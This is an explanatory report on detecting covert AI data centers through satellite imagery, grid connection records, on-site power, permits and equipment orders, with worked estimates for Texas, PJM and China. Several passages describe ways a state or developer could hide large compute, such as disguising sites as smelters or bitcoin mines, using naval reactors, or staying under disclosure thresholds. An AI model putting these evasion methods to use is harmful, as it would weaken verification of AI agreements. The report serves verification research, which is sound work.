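If a 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide releases its heat into the sea and the heat mixes through the top 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second limits the warming to 0.3 °C. Sea temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and currents off open coasts are usually faster, which would reduce the warming further. In a lake or sheltered inlet, even 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which should be detectable. HotSat-2 takes sharper images, but it does not record the infrared wavelengths needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

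Satellites would have a much better chance of detecting the construction work. Underwater servers need large pressure-resistant steel vessels, and Teague and colleagues assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards in the world could make them. About 60 ships can lay cables at sea, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Most of them broadcast their positions. Repairs would attract attention too. Meta's training run for a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s was interrupted about every three hours. A crew on land can reseat a cable in minutes, but an underwater site would need either constant visits or a huge number of spare parts.

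This is mostly theoretical for now. The largest operating installation that Teague and colleagues describe is partly submerged near Shanghai, and it was using 2.3 MW in May 2026. A data center on the shore could discharge its heat into the sea far more easily, but its building and pipes would be visible.

Teague and colleagues think the easiest way to hide a data center is to disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. Deliveries and staff would look normal, and there would be no unusual ships. Aluminum smelters use about as much electricity as a large data center, so a power line to one would not look suspicious. But a smelter also takes in raw material and sends out metal, so someone could notice if that traffic stopped. Even so, Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure none has become a data center.

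A warehouse is a worse disguise for a large site because it does not normally need a big substation or much cooling. Among American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building therefore stands out, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would need such an array. But 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital, hotel or supermarket. If somebody put the chips in a building that already had such chillers, or in a corner of somebody else's data center, a satellite image would probably show nothing unusual.

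### Checking a site and searching a country

Nearly all the successes described above started with an address or at least a county name. Some data centers have been found by chance, as when Epoch AI was looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio, and discovered Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby. But the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic.

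Software might help search the images. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW detection limit on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The classifier was trained on data centers that nobody had disguised. For a national search, the number of false alarms matters just as much as the detection limit. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to check, and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors' list would then contain 1,000 false alarms and perhaps one or two hidden data centers.

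The cost of images also limits who can search. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, covering China once would cost around $140 million. A government could afford this, and some have their own satellites, but a research group could not. The fine thermal images cover 16 square kilometers each, so a thermal survey of China would take about 600,000 images. Searchers would use free, coarse images to look for newly cleared land, new power lines and new substations, and buy detailed ones only for places that look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly proposes using satellite images to decide which sites inspectors should visit.

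A large data center typically takes 18 to 30 months to build, and Sentinel-2 passes over the site many times during excavation. The images remain available, so if an informant or an electricity record leads analysts to the building years later, they can still examine its foundations, and sometimes the planned layout of the racks, as they appeared before the roof went on.

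## Would electricity use and grid connection requests expose a large site?

A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts from the grid cannot hide this from its electricity supplier, which usually learns of the site long before it opens and meters it while it runs. A government that can demand the supplier's records can therefore find such a site. Foreign governments and independent researchers see much less, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records at all.

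### How a large user gets connected

In the United States, a developer that wants a few hundred megawatts applies to the local utility or to the company that owns the high-voltage lines. Engineers simulate the grid with the new site added to see whether any lines or transformers would overload. If the developer still wants to go ahead, it puts down a deposit, and the utility builds a substation to lower the voltage to a level the site can use. The grid operator then approves the connection, and a meter begins recording the site's electricity use.

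| Step | What the record contains | Who holds it | Rough time before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Place, size, start date, applicant's name | Utility or line owner | Two years or more, sometimes months |
| Grid study | Electrical model of the site, upgrades needed | Line owner, grid operator | A few months after the application |
| Deposit and contract | Payment, proof of control over the land | Utility | One to two years |
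| Substation and lines | Plans, permits, visible construction | Utility, regulators, satellite operators | Up to two years |
| Approval to switch on | Date and permitted load | Grid operator | Weeks or months |
| Meter | Electricity used | Utility | From the first day |

Texas has some of the most detailed rules. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to keep utilities from building expensive lines for customers who never arrive. Applicants for new sites above 75 MW must disclose whether they are pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere. They must also pay $100,000 for the grid studies and disclose whether they control the land and have backup generators for at least half their load, according to *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow. The generator disclosure would help an investigator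 tell a data center from a bitcoin mine.

ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, used to study each grid connection request separately. Its first combined study, Batch Zero, will allocate power to each project for every year from 2028 to 2032, according to *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators (Vegas, 2026). Applicants must post $50,000 of financial security per megawatt. ERCOT also checks a sample of applicants, who must produce documents such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the site's future users. An investigator could learn from the contracts who will use the chips, which satellite images cannot show.

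A developer could avoid Senate Bill 6's disclosure requirements by keeping a site just under 75 MW, which is enough power to train a frontier model by California's definition. The developer would still need a utility to connect the site.

The records are more scattered in PJM, the grid region that covers all or part of 13 states and includes northern Virginia, which has many data centers. Developers there apply to whichever company owns the lines, and each company has its own procedure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, addressed its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) to more than 40 such companies. But if a new site needs local line upgrades, the line owner must present them to other companies and interested parties for comment, so a large site can leave a trace in planning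 documents even if its application stays confidential.

The federal government is trying to make these procedures more uniform. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large users. On June 18, 2026, FERC began proceedings against every regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports. For PJM, FERC suggested defining large users as those that need at least 50 MW, charging a nonrefundable application fee, and requiring applicants to disclose similar requests.

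FERC was also concerned that PJM does not require large users to supply live consumption data or pay for phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for part of the central United States, already requires both. Its rules apply to new sites of 50 MW or more, and to sites as small as 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. FERC wants the data to keep the grid stable, but the same data would give an investigator a detailed history of each site's electricity use.

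Grid connection requests may not give early warning of a large site. Large customers of the Southwest Power Pool often request service only months before they plan to start operating, according to FERC. An investigator who relied on these requests might have less time than one who looked for cleared land in satellite images.

### Far more requests than data centers

Most of the data centers in the Texas grid connection queue have not been built, and many never will be. In June 2026, the grid operator ERCOT was tracking 474 GW of requests from large users, about 90% of it for data centers. That is more than 20 times the power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database. Record demand on the Texas grid is 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT (2026). ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a preliminary forecast counting many of the requests had demand peaking at 368 GW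 in 2032.

ERCOT's figures for April 2026, which Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down, show how little of this was real at the time:

| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under review | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on, but not operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |

Only 1.3% of the requested power was in operation. Some of the rest was for projects at an early stage, but a request costs little, and a developer can apply in several places and build wherever it gets connected first. Many companies told FERC that speculative and duplicate requests delay the studies and distort forecasts. When requests in Texas stood at just over 200 GW, 80 projects were each expected to use more than 1 GW, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. By comparison, Epoch AI's database has only two sites worldwide with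 more than 1 GW of IT power.

A hidden 380 MW site, enough for the 10^27 FLOP run, would make up less than 0.1% of the requested capacity but about 6% of the 5.9 GW in operation. Investigators would therefore do better to start with sites already drawing power. ERCOT can identify these because it bases its operating figure on the highest consumption it has observed (*Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026).

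Deposits should make the queue more useful. At $50,000 per megawatt, a 380 MW project has to post $19 million, which may deter a speculator with no customers. A serious project would pay it, because it is only about 0.2% of what the chips would cost. Even so, about 205 GW was eligible for Batch Zero in July, according to Vegas. Enverus, an energy research company, had checked 197 projects for signs of readiness and expected only 21.7 GW to be included. Enverus did not cover every project, but a tenfold gap suggests that outsiders have a poor view of even this relatively open queue.

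ERCOT's public reports give totals by stage and type of user but don't name the projects. Developers also often apply through subsidiaries with unrelated names, as Meta did in Louisiana with Laidley LLC. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request and warned that projects could lose grid access if they didn't disclose their owners and finances, according to Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The order suggests the state lacked reliable ownership information for some projects.

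ERCOT aimed to finish the Texas governor's data center audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). In September, it was also checking whether large projects were ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). If the audit succeeds, an investigator in Texas would have a list of owners to compare with chip sales.

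A false name on a grid connection request hides the owner but does little to hide the site. The utility needs to know where to run the line, and it needs a roughly accurate estimate of the load, because equipment built for 50 MW cannot carry 380 MW.

### What is knowable in China

In China, state-owned companies hold these records. State Grid serves most of the country and China Southern Power Grid serves the south. A company owned by the regional government serves western Inner Mongolia, where Huawei's Horinger campus is. Like American utilities, these companies need applications, engineering studies and meters, but outsiders have no equivalent of ERCOT's queue reports. Some summary figures are available, such as the rack occupancy that Epoch AI used in its Horinger estimate.

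A private Chinese company would therefore find it very hard to hide a large site from its own government. The government could much more easily hide one from the United States, since it can order the grid company to keep quiet. An American government project could probably get the same protection from an American utility. Grid records are most useful for enforcing domestic law, or a treaty in a country whose government wants to comply.

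Wasil and colleagues suggest using espionage to get grid data that is not otherwise available. Treaty inspectors could demand the records, but they would have to consider whether someone had altered them. Deleting one customer would not be enough to falsify the records convincingly, because the power entering a substation has to equal the power leaving it plus small losses. If 380 MW disappears from one customer's account, it has to appear in someone else's. Inspectors could check this with access to individual substations, but not with national totals alone, because 380 MW is too small to notice beside the tens of gigawatts lost across China's whole grid.

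### How 380 MW compares with other users

Few customers use as much electricity as a large AI data center, but enough do that a covert one could hide among them. The figures below for industrial plants are typical values.

| User | Average power | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 6 MW | Steady |
| Steel mill with an electric furnace, 1.5 million tons a year | 80 MW | Rises and falls with each batch |
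| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | Steady |
| 290,000 H100s | 380 MW | Steady |
| Aluminum smelter, 240,000 tons a year | 380 MW | Steady |
| Largest American cryptocurrency mines | Up to 500 MW | Steady, with pauses when power is expensive |
| New York City | 5,700 MW | Higher by day and in summer |

The figure for New York comes from Berg and Ho, who note that the city's peak is about twice its average. A city's demand falls at night, and a steel furnace draws far more while melting scrap than while workers empty and refill it. A smelter is the closest match, because its metal would solidify if the current stopped for long. A steady load of several hundred megawatts therefore narrows the search considerably without identifying a data center. (Whether finer fluctuations could reveal the type of computation is a separate problem.)

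Smaller sites are harder to single out because many more facilities use similar amounts of power. Scher and Thiergart compare the 6 MW for 5,000 H100s with the consumption of about 5,500 American homes and think this is too little to reveal a secret data center. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity, and another that over 80% of data center electricity went to computing other than AI. Both estimates are a few years old, but even an investigator with every utility's records could end up visiting many ordinary data centers.

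Efficiency improvements will make sites harder to detect through their electricity use and grid connection requests. At the current rate of improvement, even a training run that now needs 380 MW will fall below the threshold in Senate Bill 6 in about five years.

### Measuring consumption from outside

Wasil and colleagues point out that outsiders could estimate a site's computing capacity if they could measure its electricity use. The estimate would be rough if they did not know the chip type and number format, which together can change the number of FLOP performed with the same power by more than a factor of three. Such an estimate might be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP against a site with ten times the permitted capacity, but not against one slightly over the limit.

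It is much harder to measure a site's electricity use in the first place. Wasil and colleagues give a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its electricity consumption and suggested that the government had exaggerated the growth. If the method worked, it was because the mismatch concerned the whole economy. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A 380 MW site running all year would use 3.3 terawatt-hours, or about 0.03% of that, which is too little to detect in national statistics.

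Sensors can detect some grid disturbances from far away. Every generator on a connected grid turns in step, so a sudden loss of supply or demand changes the frequency everywhere. The University of Tennessee runs a network of sensors, plugged into ordinary wall sockets, that can estimate where a power plant has failed from the order in which the sensors register the disturbance.

Data centers can cause such disturbances too. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia made data centers using about 1,500 MW switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The frequency across the eastern grid rose by only about 0.05 hertz. If the effect is proportional, a 380 MW site that suddenly disconnected would raise the frequency by little more than 0.01 hertz, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. A site that runs steadily would not change the frequency, because power plants have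 already adjusted their output to match. Frequency sensors have proved useful for detecting large accidents, but they would not reveal a steady site.

Power-quality sensors measure distortions in the alternating current. Server power supplies can cause these distortions, but so can car chargers, the equipment that feeds an aluminum smelter, and many other devices. The distortion also weakens with distance and as the current passes through transformers. A sensor might help characterize a suspicious building nearby, but searching a country would require sensors all over it.

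The most direct method would be to measure the magnetic field around the power line. A 220-kilovolt line delivering 380 MW carries about 1,000 amperes, enough for a nearby instrument to detect the field easily. Inspectors could use these measurements to check a utility's meter readings. A foreign intelligence service would need an agent or a device close to the line, and would first have to know which line to measure.

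Satellite images of night lights are less promising. Economists use them as a rough measure of economic activity, since richer places tend to be brighter. But a data center's electricity goes to chips and cooling inside or beside the building, and its outdoor lighting may be no brighter than a warehouse's. The usual satellite measurements also have pixels several hundred meters wide. They might show construction at night, but they cannot show how much power the finished building uses.

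All of this makes electricity monitoring better for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one. Scher and colleagues include it in their draft treaty as one of several ways to locate chips, along with supply records, whistleblowers and inspections.

### Sites that generate their own power

A site with its own power plant may not need the grid. According to ERCOT, Texas facilities with no grid connection generally don't go through the connection process, although they may still have to register with the state's utility commission. Enverus counts 23 Texas projects, totaling about 12 GW, that have bypassed the queue by planning to generate power on site. That is twice the load of all the large users operating in April. These developers presumably just want electricity sooner. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in about four months, while Berg and Ho note that very large power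 plants have historically taken around five years.

On-site generation removes the application and the utility's meter, but adds a power plant that somebody has to build and fuel. Suppose that generators turn 40% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. A 380 MW site would then need one of the following every day:

- **Natural gas:** about 2.2 million cubic meters, which requires a pipeline.
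- **Diesel:** about 2.3 million liters, or 76 tanker trucks carrying 30,000 liters each.
- **Coal:** about 3,400 tons, or 34 rail cars carrying 100 tons each.

A site that generated its own power from gas would avoid a record at the electricity company, but the gas supplier would have a similar one. Turbine orders and permits also create records, and the turbines are visible from the air, as xAI's were in Memphis. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying 380 MW around the clock would take roughly 30 square kilometers of panels and enormous batteries. A 4 MW site, large enough for a 10^25 FLOP run, could run on less than one tanker of diesel a day. Neighbors might notice the generator noise, but the fuel deliveries would look like those to many other businesses.

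A nuclear reactor avoids both the fuel deliveries and the exhaust. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, which can each produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. One of the more powerful reactors or a few smaller ones could supply the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites, though not easily.

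This is a serious objection to relying on grid records, but it applies only to the six countries that operate nuclear-powered ships or submarines, and rival intelligence services already watch their shipyards and ports closely. Most naval reactors drive propellers through steam turbines, so using their full output for chips would mean installing much larger generators. The site would also have to get rid of about three times as much heat as one powered from the grid, because a reactor turns at most about a third of its heat into electricity and the chips turn that electricity back into heat. For a 130 MW cluster, that would be around 400 MW. The sea could absorb this on an open coast, but an inland site would need large cooling towers.

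### Sites behind an existing industrial user

A data center could also use the connection of an existing factory. The utility would then see an old customer using its normal amount of electricity, with no new application or substation. In this case, the best evidence is likely to be the factory's output.

Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that gave up 380 MW would produce about 240,000 fewer tons a year. It would also receive about 1,300 fewer tons of alumina, the raw material, each day. An analyst looking only at national production might miss the loss, which would be about 0.6% of the more than 40 million tons China makes each year. A smaller data center could take only part of a smelter's power, and the drop in output might then look like a response to a weak market.

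A bitcoin mine would disguise an AI site better than a steel mill would. A steel mill's electricity load should rise and fall with each batch, so anyone who can see the meter could notice if it didn't. A bitcoin mine has a steady load and ships no product, so watching what leaves the site would reveal little. Several American bitcoin mining companies have openly converted sites to AI, which shows that the power connections are suitable. But AI servers are more sensitive to heat and interruptions than mining machines, so a converted mine would probably need new cooling equipment and backup generators, both of which satellites can see.

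Wasil and colleagues mention putting the data center inside a power plant. This could be the hardest case to detect, because a plant already has fuel deliveries, cooling and a reason to be large. The plant would deliver less electricity to the grid than it generated, and the grid operator would notice because it has to match supply and demand. Texas regulates such arrangements openly, under a published rule on large users beside existing power plants (Texas Secretary of State, 2026). A foreign government would not have the operator's data, so it would have to estimate how much fuel the plant was burning, perhaps from its exhaust, and compare this with the power leaving on the lines.

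## What do permits and equipment orders give away?

A developer that avoids the grid still has to buy land, and it usually needs official permission to build, burn fuel and use water. Many of the resulting records are public in the United States, and some contain a number that outsiders can use to estimate a site's power. An estimate based on a count of gas turbines can be roughly right, while one based on a water permit can be too low by a factor of almost 30.

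### Land, taxes and secrecy

If zoning rules don't allow a data center on a site, the developer applies to change them or looks elsewhere. It then submits plans that show the acreage and the number of buildings. An application to South Whitehall Township in Pennsylvania, for example, covers 410 acres and six data center buildings. The number of buildings is more useful for estimating power capacity. Six buildings like Google's in Omaha would have 474 MW of IT power, and six like those at Stargate Abilene would have about 630 MW. Acreage is a poor guide because developers buy extra land for expansion, and 290,000 H100s would need only about 14 acres of floor space at the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume.

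Land records can also show how many projects are under consideration. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* reports that 17 of the 35 developments are proposed campuses.

Tax deals can also show how much a company plans to invest. Many states waive sales tax on servers if the owner promises a minimum investment and number of jobs. In Virginia, the usual minimums are $150 million and 50 jobs. At $31,000 and 1.3 kilowatts per H100, chips cost about $24 million per megawatt, so a promised $2.4 billion could pay for the chips in a 100 MW site. The real site would be smaller, since the money also has to cover buildings and cooling. Companies may also spread the investment over decades, or exaggerate it to get a better deal. The number of jobs reveals little about a site's size, because even a very large data center needs few staff once it is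 running.

Companies often keep their plans quiet until late in the process. They buy land through the same kind of subsidiaries that apply for grid connections, and they ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Bessemer, Alabama, such agreements obscured plans for a data center that would need a third of a water utility's capacity, according to an Inside Climate News story that a forum user reposted (hatrack (2025), in *Proposed "Hyperscale" Data Center Wants 1/3 Of AL Water Utility's Capacity*). In Oregon, a newspaper had to fight Google in court to learn that the company's data centers used nearly a quarter of one town's water supply, according to The Authority (2025), a water industry magazine.

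Nondisclosure agreements mostly keep information from neighbors, journalists and researchers. A court or a national regulator can still demand the files. But many ordinary projects start with an anonymous buyer and officials who won't discuss them, so an investigator cannot treat either as a sign of a covert project.

### Air permits

Anyone who installs large engines or turbines in the United States normally needs an air permit from a state or county regulator. The application states the number and type of machines and the most pollution they could emit.

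Most data centers have diesel generators for power cuts. In July 2025, Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection approved 72 "critical" generators and four "house" generators for an Amazon site, according to its *Amazon Falls Township Data Center*. Data center generators typically produce 2 to 3 MW each, so the 72 could supply 144 to 216 MW. If one in five is a spare and the site draws 1.2 times its IT power at peak, the IT power is between 96 and 144 MW. If generators back up only part of a site's load, this method gives a minimum.

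Turbines that run all the time are better evidence, but only if the owner applies for a permit. According to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025), xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis for six months before it applied, and none had a permit until July 2025, when the county approved 15. The Federation of American Scientists gives a different history, in which xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. Officials had said that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Fortune (2025) reported that a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines.

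The center had already published thermal images showing more than 30 of the turbines running. Ordinary photographs can show how many turbines are on a site, but it takes a thermal image to show how many are running. xAI built a power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In late January 2026, journalists flew a thermal camera over 27 unpermitted turbines there and found 15 of them running. Public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November (Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*).

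The number of turbines then grew much faster than the public knew. xAI had acknowledged 27 in January. By July there were 59, according to emails between regulators and the company's representatives reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). State regulators counted 69 that same month, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney).

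Dividing generating capacity by Epoch AI's peak overhead of 1.4 gives a rough figure for IT power:

- **27 turbines, 495 MW:** about 350 MW of IT power, which matches the 350 MW of cooling in the satellite image that contradicted Elon Musk's claim of 1 GW.
- **69 turbines, 1,775 MW:** about 1,270 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimate was 946 MW in August and 1,246 MW at the end of November.

The close match with the November figure is partly luck, because some turbines must be spares and xAI may have installed others before it needed them. Still, an analyst who relied on the company's count in July would have been wrong by a factor of more than three.

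xAI's January application for a permanent plant was a better clue. It covered 41 turbines that could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A gas turbine with an efficiency of 40% emits about half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 6 million tons corresponds to nearly 1,400 MW running all year. Anyone who did this calculation would have known, six months before the count of 69 came out, that xAI wanted more than a gigawatt.

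Mississippi's regulator knew about the turbines all along. In July 2025 it told xAI that they needed no permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than a year. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" and let a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, go ahead, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to keep a large power plant out of the permit files by mounting its turbines on trailers.

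### A worked example with water

Many data centers get rid of heat by evaporating water. Evaporating one liter takes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a permit that limits evaporation also limits the heat that a site can remove this way:

heat removed = liters evaporated per hour × 0.67 kilowatt-hours

In March 2026, the Susquehanna River Basin Commission, which regulates large water users in parts of Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland, raised the water limit for an Amazon campus beside a nuclear power plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. The new limit is 129,000 gallons a day of consumptive use, meaning water that does not return to the river basin. That is about 488,000 liters a day, or 20,300 an hour, which could carry away 13.6 MW of heat.

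The campus is far larger than that. Amazon got 1,600 acres rezoned for it and hoped to build 15 buildings, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Consumptive Use Application* (2024). The previous owner, Talen Energy, had planned for 960 MW, or 64 MW per building if divided equally. Amazon's first water permit allowed 60,000 gallons a day for three buildings, or 20,000 each. At that rate, the new limit is enough for about six buildings, which would use about 380 MW. The simple calculation is therefore too low by a factor of almost 30.

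Altoona Mirror's *Agency OKs data center water permit* (2026) reports an Amazon spokeswoman's statement that outside air would cool the data centers about 98% of the time, and that they would use water only in the hottest 2% of hours, or about 175 hours a year. Amazon expects to use about 4 million gallons a year. If it uses all of that in those 175 hours, the evaporation removes about 58 MW of heat. This underestimates the data centers' total heat, because the water only has to cool the incoming air by a few degrees, and the air then carries away the rest of the heat.

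Other figures in the same files are more helpful. Amazon originally asked for 277,000 gallons a day, enough for about 14 buildings at the rate in the first permit, which is close to the 15 it had planned. Outsiders can't be sure how Amazon arrived at that number. The local water company also agreed to supply up to 1.5 million gallons on days of average demand. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that 100 MW of IT power with evaporative cooling needs a peak supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day outside hot climates. By that estimate, the supply agreement would correspond to 60 to 300 MW, and the river commission's limit to only 5 to 26 MW.

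Wastewater figures can improve the calculation, because water intake minus wastewater is roughly the amount that evaporates. One large data center under construction in Indiana is allocated 8 million gallons of water and 4 million gallons of wastewater a day, so up to 4 million gallons could evaporate, removing about 420 MW of heat. An investigator might have to get the wastewater figure from the local sewage works, because data centers often discharge into a municipal sewer rather than a river.

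### Why the water signal is weakening

The Susquehanna River Basin Commission requires approval for consumptive water use above 20,000 gallons a day, averaged over 30 days, according to its *Data Centers & Water Use*. A data center cooled entirely by evaporation would reach this limit at 2.1 MW of heat. In principle, a water permit could therefore reveal a site too small for satellites to identify reliably. Anyone can look up applications on the commission's website, although Amazon requested confidentiality for parts of its own, according to *Amended Testimony* (Epstein, 2026).

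Other regions have much higher limits. Around the Great Lakes, a state or province must notify the others and let them comment before it approves a new consumptive water use above 5 million gallons a day, according to GSGP, which represents the region's governors and premiers. That would correspond to about 530 MW of heat, although states and provinces also have their own permit rules.

A site with dry cooling can avoid all of these limits. It circulates the same liquid between the servers and outdoor coolers, where fans blow air over the pipes, as in a car radiator. AI chips suit this method because liquid-cooled servers can run warmer than air-cooled ones, so outside air is cool enough for more of the year. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) predicts that new cooling systems will need little or no water.

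Low water use is not evidence that a data center is small. The developer of a 1.2 GW project in Delaware says the project will need 600,000 gallons to fill its closed loop once and then about 12.7 million gallons a year (WHYY's *How much water do data centers use?*). Evaporating all of the annual use would remove less than 4 MW of heat. The Pacific Institute (2026) found that individual data centers withdraw between 270 gallons and 3.9 million gallons a day.

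A data center with a closed loop can still cool by evaporating water. The Indiana data center has a closed loop for its servers but evaporates water outdoors on the hottest days, which is why it needs 8 million gallons. Han and colleagues find that a data center's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. An annual total can therefore hide peak-day use, the figure an investigator most needs.

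Dry cooling has a drawback for anyone trying to stay hidden. Company figures cited by Han and colleagues suggest that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. A dry site with the same computing capacity would need a bigger power supply and more fans, both of which satellites can see. Its power plant may also use a lot of water. PA Environment Daily's *Susquehanna River Basin Commission Approves Constellation Energy Water Withdrawal Requests* (2026) reports that the restart of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, intended to power data centers, received approval for consumptive use of 21 million gallons of water a day. That is more than 160 times Amazon's limit. But a power plant's water permit doesn't identify the customers who use the electricity.

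### The approvals in Xinjiang and Qinghai

American air and water permits omit the number and type of chips, which an investigator would most like to know. Documents from western China included both. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, Bloomberg reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings in Xinjiang and Qinghai and found plans for 39 data centers that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. American rules barred the sale of these chips to China. One company, Nyocor, planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers.

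About 70% of the capacity, or 80,500 chips, was meant for one state-owned data center in Yiwu County. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that site would draw about 105 MW. In 100 days it could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times California's threshold for a frontier model.

It is unclear whether the chips ever arrived. Two senior officials from the Biden administration estimated that there were about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China, less than a quarter of the number listed in the documents. People familiar with American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could deliver over 100,000, and Tom's Hardware found no direct proof that China had them or would soon get them. Construction did go ahead in Yiwu, so the plans were not entirely made up, but the developers may have exaggerated. Local officials were offering incentives, including a 20% discount on electricity,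 and a proposal with the best Nvidia chips would have looked more attractive than one with weaker, legal chips.

These companies listed the restricted chips openly because they were not hiding from the local officials who read their applications, and local governments had no reason to object. A covert project run by the central government would probably not have published its tenders. Now that the story has appeared, other Chinese developers have a reason to leave the chip model out of their applications.

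### Transformers, turbines and chillers

A large data center also needs heavy electrical and cooling equipment. A few companies make this equipment, and buyers must often order it years in advance. The wait times below are rough figures for 2025.

| Equipment | Main makers | Wait | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | About a dozen, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Hyundai and China's TBEA | 2 to 3 years | Utilities, power plants, factories |
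| High-voltage switchgear | About six, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova | 1 to 3 years | Utilities, power plants, factories |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi | 3 to 7 years | Power companies |
| Large chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin, plus smaller firms | Several months to over a year | Hospitals, offices, factories |

Manufacturers know who ordered their equipment. Those listed on a stock exchange publish the total value of their orders but rarely name the customers. A government can demand the details from companies in its territory, so the United States and its allies could see most orders for large gas turbines. They could not see TBEA's orders inside China.

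*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consulting firm Gladstone AI, suggests that outsiders could still detect a big Chinese project through its side effects. Many components of American data centers come from China. The report predicts that waits for Chinese-made generators, transformers and other critical parts will "start to lengthen mysteriously", a sign that China is diverting them to its own data centers.

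A data center's transformer order would probably change other buyers' waiting times too little to notice. If a project takes a certain fraction of a year's production, other buyers wait longer by about that fraction of a year. China built more than 400 GW of power plants in 2024, all of which needed transformers. A 380 MW data center with a full set of spares would need transformers for 760 MW, or about 0.2% of that, which would delay other buyers by less than a day. Even a 10 GW project with spares would delay them by only about 18 days. These are overestimates, because Chinese factories also make transformers for the grid and for export. By comparison, American buyers were already waiting more than two years.

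The delay would be longer if the factories took the equipment only from American orders. An analyst could check for this by comparing how long American and, say, Brazilian customers wait for the same model. A worldwide shortage would delay both groups. But tariffs, export restrictions or a trade dispute could also delay only the American orders, even without a secret data center.

Harris and Harris acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote, writing that if China is clever about it, Americans will blame the delays on higher demand, competition for rush orders and ordinary shipping problems. All of these causes are real. American waits for large transformers had already more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, as utilities replaced old equipment and connected new power plants while manufacturers ran short of specialized steel and skilled workers. Many data center parts were on multi-year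 back order when the report came out, Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Longer delays are very weak evidence of a Chinese project because we would expect them even without one.

Individual orders are more informative than average delays, but they rarely identify a data center on their own. A 380 MW site might need five or six transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes each, including a spare or two. That is a small share of the roughly 750 large transformers American buyers bought in 2019, nearly all for ordinary utilities, power plants and factories. An order for 200 large chillers to one address would stand out more, because a hospital needs only a few, but a contractor could split the order among several manufacturers.

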